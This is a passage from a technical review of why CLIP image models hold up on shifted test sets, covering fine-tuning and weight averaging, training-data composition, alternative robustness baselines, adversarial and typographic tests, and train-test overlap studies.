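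Training all of CLIP's weights leaves it less accurate on shifted images than training only its classifier. Using the same large CLIP model as OpenAI, Wortsman and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy to 86.2% by training the whole network, but average accuracy on five shifted sets fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. Their training started from the text-based classifier, so the drop was not caused by starting with a classifier that lacked the category descriptions. For a smaller CLIP model, *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that ImageNet accuracy rose from 63.4% to 75.9% while the shifted average fell from 48.7% to 44.2%.

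How much accuracy CLIP loses on the shifted sets depends on training settings that barely affect its ImageNet score. Wortsman and colleagues trained the same CLIP model twice, for ten passes each time, with different learning rates, which control how far the weights move at each step. The results differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets. A developer who tunes such settings on ImageNet alone has almost no way of noticing the larger difference. This is a more practical reason to distrust the benchmark than the original experiment gave, because both models had trained on the same images and had nearly the same score.

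Yet CLIP usually stays more robust than an ordinary ImageNet model even after training on ImageNet. Crabbé and colleagues compared CLIP models with networks of the same design that had learned from ImageNet alone. Those networks had no effective robustness and typically kept less than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets. Fine-tuned CLIP models were less robust than zero-shot ones but in almost all cases still clearly robust. If fitting to ImageNet caused the whole gap between zero-shot CLIP and ImageNet models, the fine-tuned models should have been about as fragile as the ImageNet-only networks. Fitting therefore explains part of the gap, and the rest depends on what the model had learned beforehand. However, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) tested pre-trained models on out-of-distribution images after fine-tuning them on specialised tasks, and concluded in *ImageNet-RIB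 Benchmark* that a large pre-training dataset does not always preserve robustness.

### Keeping the gain without the loss

Wortsman and colleagues also found a simple way to avoid most of the damage, which they call WiSE-FT. They keep a copy of the zero-shot model, fine-tune another copy on ImageNet, and average the two, weight by weight:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Here θ₀ stands for all the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned one. α = 0 gives zero-shot CLIP and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either.

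| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 69.1 | 60.9 | 89.0 | 77.7 |
| Trained classifier only | 85.2 | 72.6 | 75.8 | 67.2 | 58.7 | 85.3 | 76.1 |
| Whole network trained | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 63.3 | 57.9 | 79.8 | 65.4 |
| Averaged weights, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 71.1 | 64.7 | 89.4 | 79.9 |

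These percentages come from Wortsman and colleagues' own runs, so the first two rows differ slightly from OpenAI's figures. The averaged model beats both the zero-shot model and the fully fine-tuned one on every set. Choosing the best α after seeing the results adds only about half a point to the average across the shifted test sets, so the method does not depend on using the test sets to choose α.

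It is surprising that averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models works, because averaging two networks trained from different random starting points normally produces one that does no better than guessing. Here the fine-tuned model began as a copy of the zero-shot model, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights. The extra accuracy is easiest to explain when only the classifier differs, because averaging the weights then amounts to averaging the two models' scores. The zero-shot model's scores favour one class more clearly on shifted images, and the fine-tuned model's scores do so on ImageNet. When the two disagree, the average therefore tends to follow the model better suited to the image.

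The averaged model is hard to reconcile with the cheating hypothesis. It keeps the whole ImageNet gain of about ten points and does better than zero-shot CLIP on the shifted images. Training on ImageNet evidently taught CLIP something useful for other pictures, and the higher score did not require the losses seen in OpenAI's experiment.

But most of the gain is still on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Compared with zero-shot CLIP, the averaged model gains 10.2 points on ImageNet and 9.0 on ImageNetV2, but an average of only 2.1 on the other four sets and 0.4 on renditions. The ImageNet gain is about five times the average gain on those four sets, though accuracy fell on none of them. OpenAI's claim about measurement therefore holds up better than its claim about cheating, because a gain from training on ImageNet overstates the improvement elsewhere whether or not the training does any harm.

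Newer methods show the same pattern. *TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model close to an average of all its earlier versions during training. With this method, a mid-sized CLIP model rose from 68.3% to 82.8% on ImageNet and from 58.4% to 64.1% on average across the five shifted sets. It gained 12 points on ImageNetV2 but less than 2 on ImageNet-R. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) penalises complexity during fine-tuning and reports better results than ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet and all five shifted sets.

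In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) examined how fine-tuning changes CLIP internally. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that breaks CLIP's representation of a picture into many features, such as "ladder" or "red paint", with only a few active at a time. After ordinary fine-tuning, only 19% of the features that zero-shot CLIP had used for a picture were still active. The team then fine-tuned CLIP with a penalty for activating features that had been inactive for that picture, which encourages the model to re-weight the features already active. This version kept 78% of the features and reached 82.9% on ImageNet, compared with 81.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. It averaged 64.6% on four shifted test sets, compared with 59.5% for zero-shot CLIP.

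The zero-shot model had called one picture of a pirate ship a schooner. The schooner and pirate-ship features were both already active, and training made the pirate-ship feature the stronger one. The model seems to have learned where ImageNet draws the lines between its categories. A plain penalty on any change in CLIP's output did almost as well, with 82.8% and 64.5%, so the feature dictionary isn't essential to the accuracy.

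The ImageNet gain may still come partly from spurious cues, because a feature that CLIP already has can be misleading. In a small experiment, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues taught a model to read grey handwritten digits, then planted a cue by fine-tuning it on coloured digits, with 0 to 4 nearly always red and 5 to 9 nearly always blue. Ordinary fine-tuning cut its accuracy on the grey digits from 96.8% to 59.0%. When fine-tuning was guided by a teacher that averaged the model's earlier versions, the model mastered the coloured task and lost almost no accuracy on the grey digits. A model may therefore be able to pick up a misleading cue and still do well where the cue is absent.

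## Why CLIP held up on other images

Not being trained on ImageNet explains only part of CLIP's advantage. The rest could come from the captions, number or variety of its training images. Fang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by training models that differed in one respect at a time.

### Five possible causes

Five factors might explain why CLIP held up on other images: the size of its training set, the distribution its training images come from, the use of captions in training, the use of written descriptions at test time, and the contrastive loss, which penalises the model for failing to match images with their captions.

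The size of CLIP's training set was the easiest explanation to rule out, because more data of the same kind only moves a model along the accuracy line. The 400 million images therefore help explain CLIP's ImageNet score, but not why CLIP lies above the line.

To test captions, Fang and colleagues needed pictures that had both captions and labels. The people who uploaded ImageNet's Flickr photographs had added titles, descriptions and tags, but the standard ImageNet release omits this text. The team recovered it using a list of 14.2 million web addresses that ImageNet's makers had published in 2011. They kept the 642,147 Flickr pictures in the ImageNet contest's 1,000 categories, then removed those outside the contest's training set and any with profane text. They named the remaining 463,622 pictures ImageNet-Captions. The text is what people wrote about their photographs (one picture of a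 payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night"), but for 94% of the pictures it includes the name of the category.

The team then trained two models with the same image encoder on these pictures. One learned to match each picture to its Flickr text, as CLIP does, and the other learned the ordinary labels. The two had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP, whereas the first should have had more if captions made models robust. Giving the caption-trained model OpenAI's text encoder, which had already learned from 400 million pairs, raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

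Fang and colleagues ran the reverse test, keeping the varied pictures but removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr pictures with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on it are more robust than ImageNet models. They started from a network trained on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a method that makes altered copies of each picture and teaches the network to recognise which copies come from the same one. They then searched the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet categories and kept the 1.7 million pictures whose text matched exactly one category. They trained the network on these as an ordinary classifier, using the matched names as labels and no language model.

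| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all the captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then matched labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The classifier had nearly the same accuracy as CLIP and similar effective robustness.

The other two possible causes, the category descriptions and contrastive training, also contributed little. The team tried more than a hundred ways of describing the categories to a trained CLIP model, some with random words around the category name. Some descriptions raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, and mixing random guesses into its predictions had the same effect. Models trained on ImageNet with three image-only contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness.

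Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution explains almost all of CLIP's robustness. On this account, language helps indirectly, because captions let developers train on a huge variety of unlabelled pictures.

### How much language matters

These experiments are limited by their weak models. The best caption-trained model on ImageNet-Captions got 31.5% on ImageNet and only 2.7% on sketches, and at that level a real benefit from language could be hard to see. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, warn that trends among weak models may not extend to strong ones when the loss function changes. They compared CLIP-style models with ordinary classifiers trained on labels found by searching the captions. The classifiers were always less robust than CLIP on YFCC but sometimes more robust on LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures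 from across the web.

Caption selection also mattered. A CLIP model trained on about two million randomly chosen YFCC pictures got 11.9% on ImageNet and 5.4% on the shifted sets. A model trained on a similar number, chosen because their captions matched an improved list of category names, got 16.7% and 10.8%. Language and loss function can evidently make a difference, but whether they help or hurt depends on the data.

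Larger experiments give more support to the view that language is not essential. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained CLIP models and image-only models on the same two billion web pictures. They then attached each to a language model and tested it on 16 sets of questions about pictures. The image-only models did better on average at five billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and above. When the team trained image-only models on ImageNet instead, larger models did no better than smaller ones.

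*DINOv3* (2025) includes a test of distribution shift, which questions about pictures do not provide. Its image-only model has seven billion parameters and, with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures, gets 91.1% on ImageNet-R, 71.3% on ImageNet-Sketch and 79.0% on ObjectNet. The strongest language-trained model in the comparison, fitted to ImageNet in the same way, gets 92.2%, 71.9% and 80.2%. A model can therefore do very well on shifted images without learning from captions, and with a classifier fitted to ImageNet. But billions of web pictures aren't enough by themselves. Fan and colleagues' largest image-only model has as many parameters as DINOv3 but gets only 75.6% on ImageNet-R.

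### Which pictures help

If CLIP's robustness comes from its training data, some sources may be better than others. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models separately on six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. Models from all six followed the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy. On the other shifts, the sources differed widely and none was always best. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, while Reddit gave the greatest effective robustness on ObjectNet.

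Training on two sources did not combine their strengths. When Nguyen and colleagues mixed 7.5 million pictures from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION, the resulting line lay between the lines for the separate sources. Changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pictures doubled the training data but did not lift the line above that of the better source.

A simplified mathematical model suggests why. Suppose there are two categories, and a linear classifier has to learn the direction that separates them. Each test set has its own ideal direction, at an angle φ from the one the training data teach, and its own ratio s of signal to noise. For large datasets, accuracy on the two test sets is

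acc₁ = Φ(q · s₁ · cos φ₁)

acc₂ = Φ(q · s₂ · cos φ₂)

Φ is the bell curve's cumulative function, as before, and q collects the effects of the number of examples, the noise in them and the training method. Undoing Φ and dividing one equation by the other removes q:

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = [(s₂ · cos φ₂) / (s₁ · cos φ₁)] · Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

More data or a better method moves a model along this line. Changing the slope requires changing the angles, which means training on different pictures. Mixing two sources gives an intermediate direction and so an intermediate slope. Real networks are far more complicated, but the result fits Fang and colleagues' finding about size and the experiments with mixtures.

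It also suggests that "diversity" is too vague an explanation, since adding a second source makes a dataset more diverse in one sense. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested the effect of varying visual style while keeping the amount of training data comparable. CLIP models trained almost entirely on photographs correctly classified 19.5% of sketches in a set of test categories. Accuracy rose to 30.1% when the training data also included paintings, clip art and other non-photographic styles, but no set of sketches. It reached 44.3% when the data included sketches of the tested categories.

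Training on varied styles helps a model with a style it has not seen, but much less than training on that style does. Likewise, retraining CLIP on web data without renditions removes most of its advantage. The benefit also depends on how closely the styles are related. On very rough drawings made in a few seconds, CLIP's accuracy was 50.7% for the categories it had seen drawn that way, but only 1.7% for the others. Ordinary classifiers also became more robust as Kempf and colleagues added styles, but CLIP stayed ahead of them, perhaps because captions carry more information than labels. That lead is a reason to think language contributes something.

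*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data, and finds that careful data selection matters more than volume.

### ImageNet as the only reference

The effective-robustness figures so far all use ImageNet accuracy to predict accuracy on other images, although CLIP was not trained on ImageNet. If CLIP's ImageNet score understates its ability, the prediction will be too low, and CLIP will look robust when it exceeds that prediction.

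In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem by changing the reference test set. They held back some YFCC images as a second test set and took the labels from the captions. Models trained on YFCC looked more robust on ImageNetV2 when expected accuracy was based on ImageNet results, but models trained on ImageNet looked more robust when it was based on YFCC results.

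Their solution is to use both references at once. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on held-back pictures from the other training set, the expected accuracy on shifted images is

β(x, y) = logit⁻¹(a · logit(x) + b · logit(y) + c)

The constants a, b and c come from a fit to the results of many models, including some trained on mixtures of the two datasets. The fit is now a plane instead of a line, and a model's effective robustness is its height above that plane.

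The plane fits much better than the line. For ImageNet and LAION models tested on ImageNet-R, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation, and the two accuracies together explained 98%. Averaged over four shifts, the effective robustness of the LAION models fell from 5.96 points to 0.00. Shi and colleagues had fitted the original line to all the models together, so the ImageNet models started below it, at −5.05 points. They also moved to about zero, which closed the 11-point gap between the two groups. The effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77.

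The result was similar for larger LAION-trained CLIP models that were not used in the fitting. Their average advantage fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although they kept a 7.5-point advantage on ImageNet-R. Models made by averaging fine-tuned and zero-shot weights kept an average advantage of 4.7 points when they started from LAION-trained models, but Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because the training distribution of an averaged model is unclear.

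A defender of CLIP can point out that the method requires pictures from each model's training data, which OpenAI has not released for CLIP, so the result applies to OpenAI's own model only by analogy. They can also argue that the second reference may remove part of what the test is supposed to measure. LAION contains many renditions, so a test set drawn from it probably does too, and a model that does well there can already handle varied pictures. That ability is still useful even if nothing is left over after subtracting it. Nguyen and colleagues add that "in-distribution" has no clear meaning for a model trained on general web data. They prefer to check whether accuracy changes between two related test sets, such as ImageNet and its sketches, because a perfectly robust model would be equally accurate on both.

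These replies are good for deciding which model to use on varied pictures, but weaker for deciding whether CLIP has a better way of generalising. Shi and colleagues' result suggests that it mostly does not. A model's accuracy on the shifted sets is about what one would expect from how well it handles the kinds of picture in both training sets.

### Altered images and attacks

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoZ, a benchmark that combines OpenAI's seven natural shifts with three synthetic shifts and 11 kinds of adversarial attack. The table gives some of the results, comparing standard ImageNet training with CLIP training for two image-encoder designs.

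| Test set (accuracy, %) | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/32, standard | ViT-B/32, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 59.9 | 78.7 | 63.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.7 | 52.6 | 71.2 | 55.7 |
| ObjectNet | 35.8 | 39.8 | 43.8 | 43.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.2 | 35.5 | 32.6 | 42.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.1 | 60.5 | 44.7 | 69.3 |
| ImageNet-C (noise, blur, weather and so on) | 39.2 | 26.7 | 50.8 | 40.3 |
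| Stylized ImageNet (altered textures) | 20.2 | 12.7 | 30.6 | 17.2 |
| ImageNet-T (a wrong category name written on the picture) | 68.7 | 22.6 | 75.0 | 45.1 |

CLIP is far ahead on renditions and sketches but behind on all three kinds of altered picture. Wang and colleagues describe this as a significant drop in robustness. That is too strong for ImageNet-C, where these CLIP models are only 10 to 13 points behind, compared with about 16 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures. It is fairer to conclude that CLIP lacks the advantage here that it has on natural shifts.

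Results are mixed for ordinary adversarial attacks, which change pixels slightly to fool a model. An attack that works out its changes by repeatedly querying the model left the standard ResNet-50 with 57.9% accuracy and CLIP's ResNet-50 with 30.5%. The two models did about equally well against changes prepared on a different network, but that network was also a ResNet, which may have made the changes more effective against the standard model. Wang and colleagues report that CLIP's average effective robustness under these attacks is comparable to that of standard models.

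Writing on a picture misleads CLIP far more often than it misleads the standard network. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP gave the written word as its answer for 40% of the pictures, compared with 0.03% for the standard network. CLIP has learned to connect images with text, including text inside the image, so this weakness comes directly from its training.

Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP does poorly on synthetic shifts because its training data lack such pictures. That explanation is doubtful for ImageNet-C. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found noisy, blurred and compressed pictures in LAION, and CLIP's data also come from the web. They argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests web-trained models on anything new, and built a replacement from six artificial distortions, such as turning a picture into a mosaic of other pictures. In a laboratory comparison with 19 people,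 the best models matched or beat the best human observers. Some newer models therefore cope well with such distortions, although the original CLIP had no special advantage on them.

### What this means for the two claims

Fang and colleagues' experiments support a narrower version of OpenAI's claim that fitting to the benchmark causes the gap. A classifier trained to name ImageNet's categories was about as robust as CLIP when it learned from YFCC images, while a caption-trained model was fragile when it learned from ImageNet images. The problem is training on one narrow collection of photographs, and aiming at the benchmark's categories does no obvious harm. DINOv3 adds that a classifier fitted to ImageNet can still be highly accurate on other images if the underlying network has learned from enough other pictures.

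OpenAI presented the smaller gap between CLIP's ImageNet score and its scores on other datasets as a benefit of zero-shot testing, but much of the difference from ordinary models reflects CLIP's training data and the choice of ImageNet as the reference. A zero-shot ImageNet score still predicts accuracy on sketches and renditions better than an ordinary model's score does. It is not reliably better for blurred pictures, and CLIP's 59.9% is a badly misleading guide to its accuracy on pictures with writing on them.

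## Overlap between CLIP's training images and its test images

If most of CLIP's robustness comes from its training images, some of it may come from training on images much like those in the tests. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are unfamiliar to a model trained only on ImageNet's photographs, but they may be much more familiar to one trained on images from the web.

Overlap can mean that the training data contains a test image itself, or only that it contains many images of the same kind of object, though few people would call the second case a leak. Researchers first looked for exact copies and have since looked for broader kinds of overlap, and the results have been quite different.

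### Copies of the test images

Radford and colleagues left copies of test images in CLIP's training data and estimated afterwards how much the copies had helped. Removing them all before training would have required knowing every dataset on which anyone might later test the model.

To find the copies, the team first used CLIP's own image encoder to look for training pictures whose features were very close to those of a test picture. This produced both false matches and missed copies. Two different footballs, or two flowers of the same species, came out as almost identical because CLIP's features mostly reflect what a picture shows. Two versions of the same photograph of fur or stripes could come out far apart if different software had resized them. The team therefore trained a separate detector on about 30 million of the training pictures. They cropped, stretched, rotated, compressed and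 recoloured the pictures, and trained the detector to match each altered picture to its original. By the end of training it did this almost perfectly.

For each test dataset, the team inspected the detector's matches by eye and set a similarity threshold high enough that nearly everything above it was a real copy. Test images above the threshold formed a subset called Overlap, and the rest formed a subset called Clean. The full dataset was All. The team's estimate of the inflation is the accuracy on All minus the accuracy on Clean. If o is the share of test images in Overlap, then

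acc(All) = o · acc(Overlap) + (1 − o) · acc(Clean)

and therefore

acc(All) − acc(Clean) = o · [acc(Overlap) − acc(Clean)]

Copies can inflate a score substantially only if there are many of them and CLIP does much better on them than on other images.

Of the 35 datasets the team checked, nine had no detectable overlap. Most of these were synthetic or specialised datasets, such as MNIST's handwritten digits, whose images people seldom post online as ordinary pictures. ObjectNet had none because its photographs are newer than CLIP's training data. Across all 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2% and the average was 3.2%. The overlapping images changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets, and only two of those changes were statistically significant after a correction for the number of datasets tested.

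The largest gain was 0.6 points, on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs in which 12.1% of the test images had copies in the training data. CLIP was therefore about 5 points more accurate on the copied images than on the others (0.6 / 0.121). About 260 of Birdsnap's 2,149 test images had copies, so 5 points amounts to about 13 extra correct answers.

Country211 had far more overlap but a smaller gain. The task is to identify which of 211 countries a photograph was taken in, and OpenAI built the dataset from a Flickr collection that also supplied part of CLIP's training data. Copies made up 21.5% of the test images but raised overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, so CLIP scored less than 1 point higher on them than on the other test images. The team found that many of the copied photographs' captions did not mention the place. Training on a test picture doesn't help much if the accompanying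 text leaves out the answer, whereas a test question that leaks into a language model's training text may appear there with its answer.

The detector may have missed some copies, since nobody could check its matches against all 400 million training images. If it found only half of the copies in Birdsnap, the true overlap would be 24.2%, and the missed copies would be in the Clean subset, raising its accuracy as well. If they helped as much as the detected copies, the true inflation would be about 1.4 points instead of 0.6, which is still small. At the median overlap of 2.2%, copies would add only 1.1 points even for a model that classified all of them correctly and only half of the other images.

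A harder problem is that the Overlap and Clean images may differ in difficulty. On Kinetics-700, a dataset of video clips, CLIP appeared to do 20% worse on the Overlap images because many of them were black frames between scenes. On CIFAR-100, the detector often confused different birds or planes because the pictures are tiny. Less obvious differences could hide a real benefit from copies or create a false one. Radford and colleagues note that two earlier teams found similar overlap in large image collections, with little effect on accuracy. One of those teams also removed the duplicates before training and got much the same result.

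### Pictures that resemble the test images

A detector built to find copies would not flag a different drawing of the same teapot in the same style. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined such look-alikes in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using the 400 million images in LAION-400M in place of CLIP's unreleased training data. They measured similarity with a CLIP model's image encoder. CLIP's features are poor at finding copies because they also match images that only share content and style, but this made them useful for finding look-alikes.

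LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 1,553 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch (3.1%), while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 18. But ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 1,336 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, compared with 70 in LAION-400M. By this measure, sample contamination is a bigger concern for the ImageNet scores of models trained on ImageNet than for CLIP's.

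CLIP did much better on test images that closely resembled images in its training data. It correctly classified 35% of the sketches least like anything in LAION and up to 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates in LAION. This does not show that the similar training images caused the difference, because a plain, typical drawing of a dog is likely to resemble many others on the web and is probably also easier to recognise.

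To test how similar training pictures affect accuracy, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed pictures from the training set and trained new models from scratch. They started from LAION-200M, which they had made by removing near-identical and very similar pictures from LAION-400M. When they took out the 50, 100 or 150 million pictures most similar to ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy on the sketches fell much faster than when they took out the same number at random. Removing the 100 million least similar pictures did not lower accuracy. That half of the training set evidently contributed little to this test, but several of the models did worse on MNIST and on street numbers without such pictures.

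Removing 50 million pictures takes out much more than close look-alikes, so the team designed a more precise cut based on what they call the similarity gap. For a test image t and a training set D, they find the most similar training picture:

s(t, D) = max s(t, x), over all pictures x in D

The similarity gap is the set of similarities between each test image and its closest training image. The team aims to give the web data the same gap as ImageNet, so that no test image has a closer neighbour in one than in the other. Suppose the ImageNet picture closest to a sketch of a teapot has a similarity of 0.6. The team removes every web picture whose similarity to that sketch is above 0.6, and does the same for every other test image. They also add ImageNet's training images to the web data, so that the closest ImageNet picture is always present.

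For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, it removed 5.7 million, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. For each of the other four test sets, including ObjectNet, it removed fewer than 400,000 images, and accuracy hardly changed. Repeating the experiment without ImageNet's images gave similar results, with accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch falling from 48.6% to 43.2%.

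The model trained without the closest look-alikes of ImageNet-Sketch got 68.3% on ImageNet. Based on the trend in accuracy for ordinary ImageNet models, a model with that score would be expected to get only about 14% on the sketches, but this one got 44.8%. About 30 points of its advantage therefore remained after the look-alikes were removed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP's performance was "not so much the result of a high train-test similarity", and that CLIP had used the scale and diversity of its data to learn more general features.

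The first half of that conclusion holds for the closest look-alikes, but the second does not follow, because the method equalised the similarity of the nearest picture but not the number of pictures that were nearly as close. After the cut, the web data still contained almost 8.9 million pictures within 10% of the similarity limit for some sketch, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. The team also pointed out that drawings of other animals and objects remained, so the model may have learned about sketches from those.

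### Training on photographs alone

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, largely the same group as in 2023, investigated that possibility in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). This time they studied domain contamination, or whether the training data contained renditions of any subject. OpenAI's team had already written that CLIP's large gain on ImageNet-R probably reflected the "creative content" in its training data.

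Sorting 200 million pictures by style required an automatic classifier trained on labelled examples. One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Pictures that kept the fine texture of real surfaces counted as photographs, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. A tattoo on a visible arm was ambiguous. Two other people relabelled 3,000 of the pictures, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them.

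The team trained several classifiers on these labels and set the best two strictly enough that about 98% of the images they accepted as photographs or renditions were classified correctly. As a result, nearly two-thirds of LAION-200M fell into neither group. The rest formed LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions.

They also ran the classifiers on the 2023 web data, from which the earlier team had removed look-alikes of all six test sets, and found at least 11 million renditions still there. The 2023 experiment had therefore compared two training sets that were both full of renditions. It could measure how much a model gains from close look-alikes of the test sketches, but not how much it gains from having seen sketches at all.

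The test sets were also mixed. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous. A model that recognised only photographs would classify some of these correctly, so the team also made clean versions of the test sets. They then trained CLIP models on image sets of equal size. The table shows average accuracy on five clean sets of photographs and seven clean sets of renditions.

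| Training data (57 million pictures) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random pictures from LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Training without renditions cuts accuracy on them by more than half. The photographs-only model is slightly more accurate on photographs, so it is not simply a worse model. A modest share of renditions is evidently enough, since the model trained on the random set reached 39.6% although only about 8 to 14% of the set's pictures were clearly renditions and many others were ambiguous.

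This changes the meaning of the 30 points that remained after the look-alikes were removed. CLIP's training data still included renditions, so those points are no longer evidence that it could apply its knowledge of photographs to an unfamiliar style. When the team removed the renditions, CLIP's effective robustness on that style fell close to that of models trained on ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that the new result directly challenges the 2023 one. The measurements are compatible, because renditions in general can explain most of CLIP's accuracy on sketches even though copies and close look-alikes explain little of it.

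Training on photographs still helps the model recognise drawings, though much less efficiently than training on drawings does. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, since the test sets have hundreds of possible answers. The team also found that a model trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions in its training data to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

The photographs-only models had as much effective robustness as ordinary LAION models on three test sets of photographs, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, so renditions in the training data cannot explain why CLIP does well there. The web's photographs may include many household objects seen from odd angles, which would overlap with ObjectNet as the web's sketches overlap with sketch test sets. Nobody has tested this by removing such photographs from the training data, which would be hard to do. The 2023 paper notes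 a similar difficulty with ImageNet-A, whose images have no common style that a classifier could pick out.

The experiment has other limits. All the models used one small version of CLIP's image encoder, and the largest training set was about a seventh of the size of OpenAI's. But the ratio between the two kinds of model was nearly constant from 4 million to 57 million pictures, at about 0.4 on most rendition sets, which gives some reason to expect the same at larger scales. The team compared only two broad styles, photographs and renditions. They did not study the effect of the ambiguous pictures or match the objects shown in the two collections, so some of the difference could come from what people tend to draw rather than from how drawings look.

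CLIP can recognise most of the paintings and cartoons in ImageNet-R. Its score there is misleading only as evidence of how well it would recognise images in a style missing from its web training data.

### How often CLIP has seen a concept

Overlap in subject matter is broader still. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. Most were objects such as goldfish, but some were scenes or actions. The team counted how often each concept appeared in five training datasets, the largest of which was LAION-400M.

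An image counted only if its caption named the concept and an automatic tagger also detected the concept there. Both checks were necessary because captions often have little to do with their images. The image and caption shared none of the concepts in 5% of LAION-400M pairs and 36% of YFCC-15M pairs.

The researchers compared these counts with the results of 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate images. For the CLIP models, accuracy on a concept rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency f:

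accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀ f

The constants a and b depend on the model and the task. Accuracy is b points higher for a concept with ten times as many training images, so a concept with 10,000 images is b points ahead of one with 1,000, which is b points ahead of one with 100.

The training data is more likely to contain close look-alikes of test images for frequent concepts, which could explain why accuracy rises with frequency. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets, using the method from the 2023 look-alike study, and trained a new model. Its accuracy was substantially lower, but still rose steadily with the logarithm of concept frequency. Accuracy followed the same trend in models trained on 30 million artificial images with artificial captions, whose mix of concepts was deliberately different from the web's.

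In all the training sets, over two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the set. Concepts rare in one set also tended to be rare in the others, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, so adding another web crawl would do little to make them less rare. The team chose 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and collected 130,000 test images of them. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these images than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for the larger models.

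Udandarao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's results do not amount to zero-shot generalisation. That is true in the older sense of the term, which requires new categories, but not in Radford and colleagues' broader sense. The claim that models need exponentially more data rests mainly on comparing common and rare concepts within the same model, not on training a model with more pictures of one concept and measuring the change in accuracy. Rare concepts may be harder for other reasons. A wormsnake, for example, is difficult to tell from other small brown snakes however many pictures of it there are.

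OpenAI's experiments come closer to changing the frequencies directly. The team trained two CLIP models of the same size on the same number of pictures, one on Flickr photographs from YFCC and the other on a sample of OpenAI's full collection. Across the test datasets, the Flickr model averaged 29.6% zero-shot accuracy and the other model 30.0%. But the Flickr model got 48.6% on a dataset of flowers, compared with 21.7% for the other model, and 19.9% on Birdsnap, compared with 4.5%. On a dataset of car models it got only 3.8%, compared with 10.9%. Radford and colleagues suspect that the differences come from how many relevant pictures each collection contained, since photographers on Flickr like birds and flowers.

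MNIST is the extreme case, since CLIP's training data contained almost no images like its handwritten digits. CLIP scored 88.4% on the digits, below the 92.5% that logistic regression scored using raw pixels, even though CLIP scored 90% at reading single words cropped from photographs.

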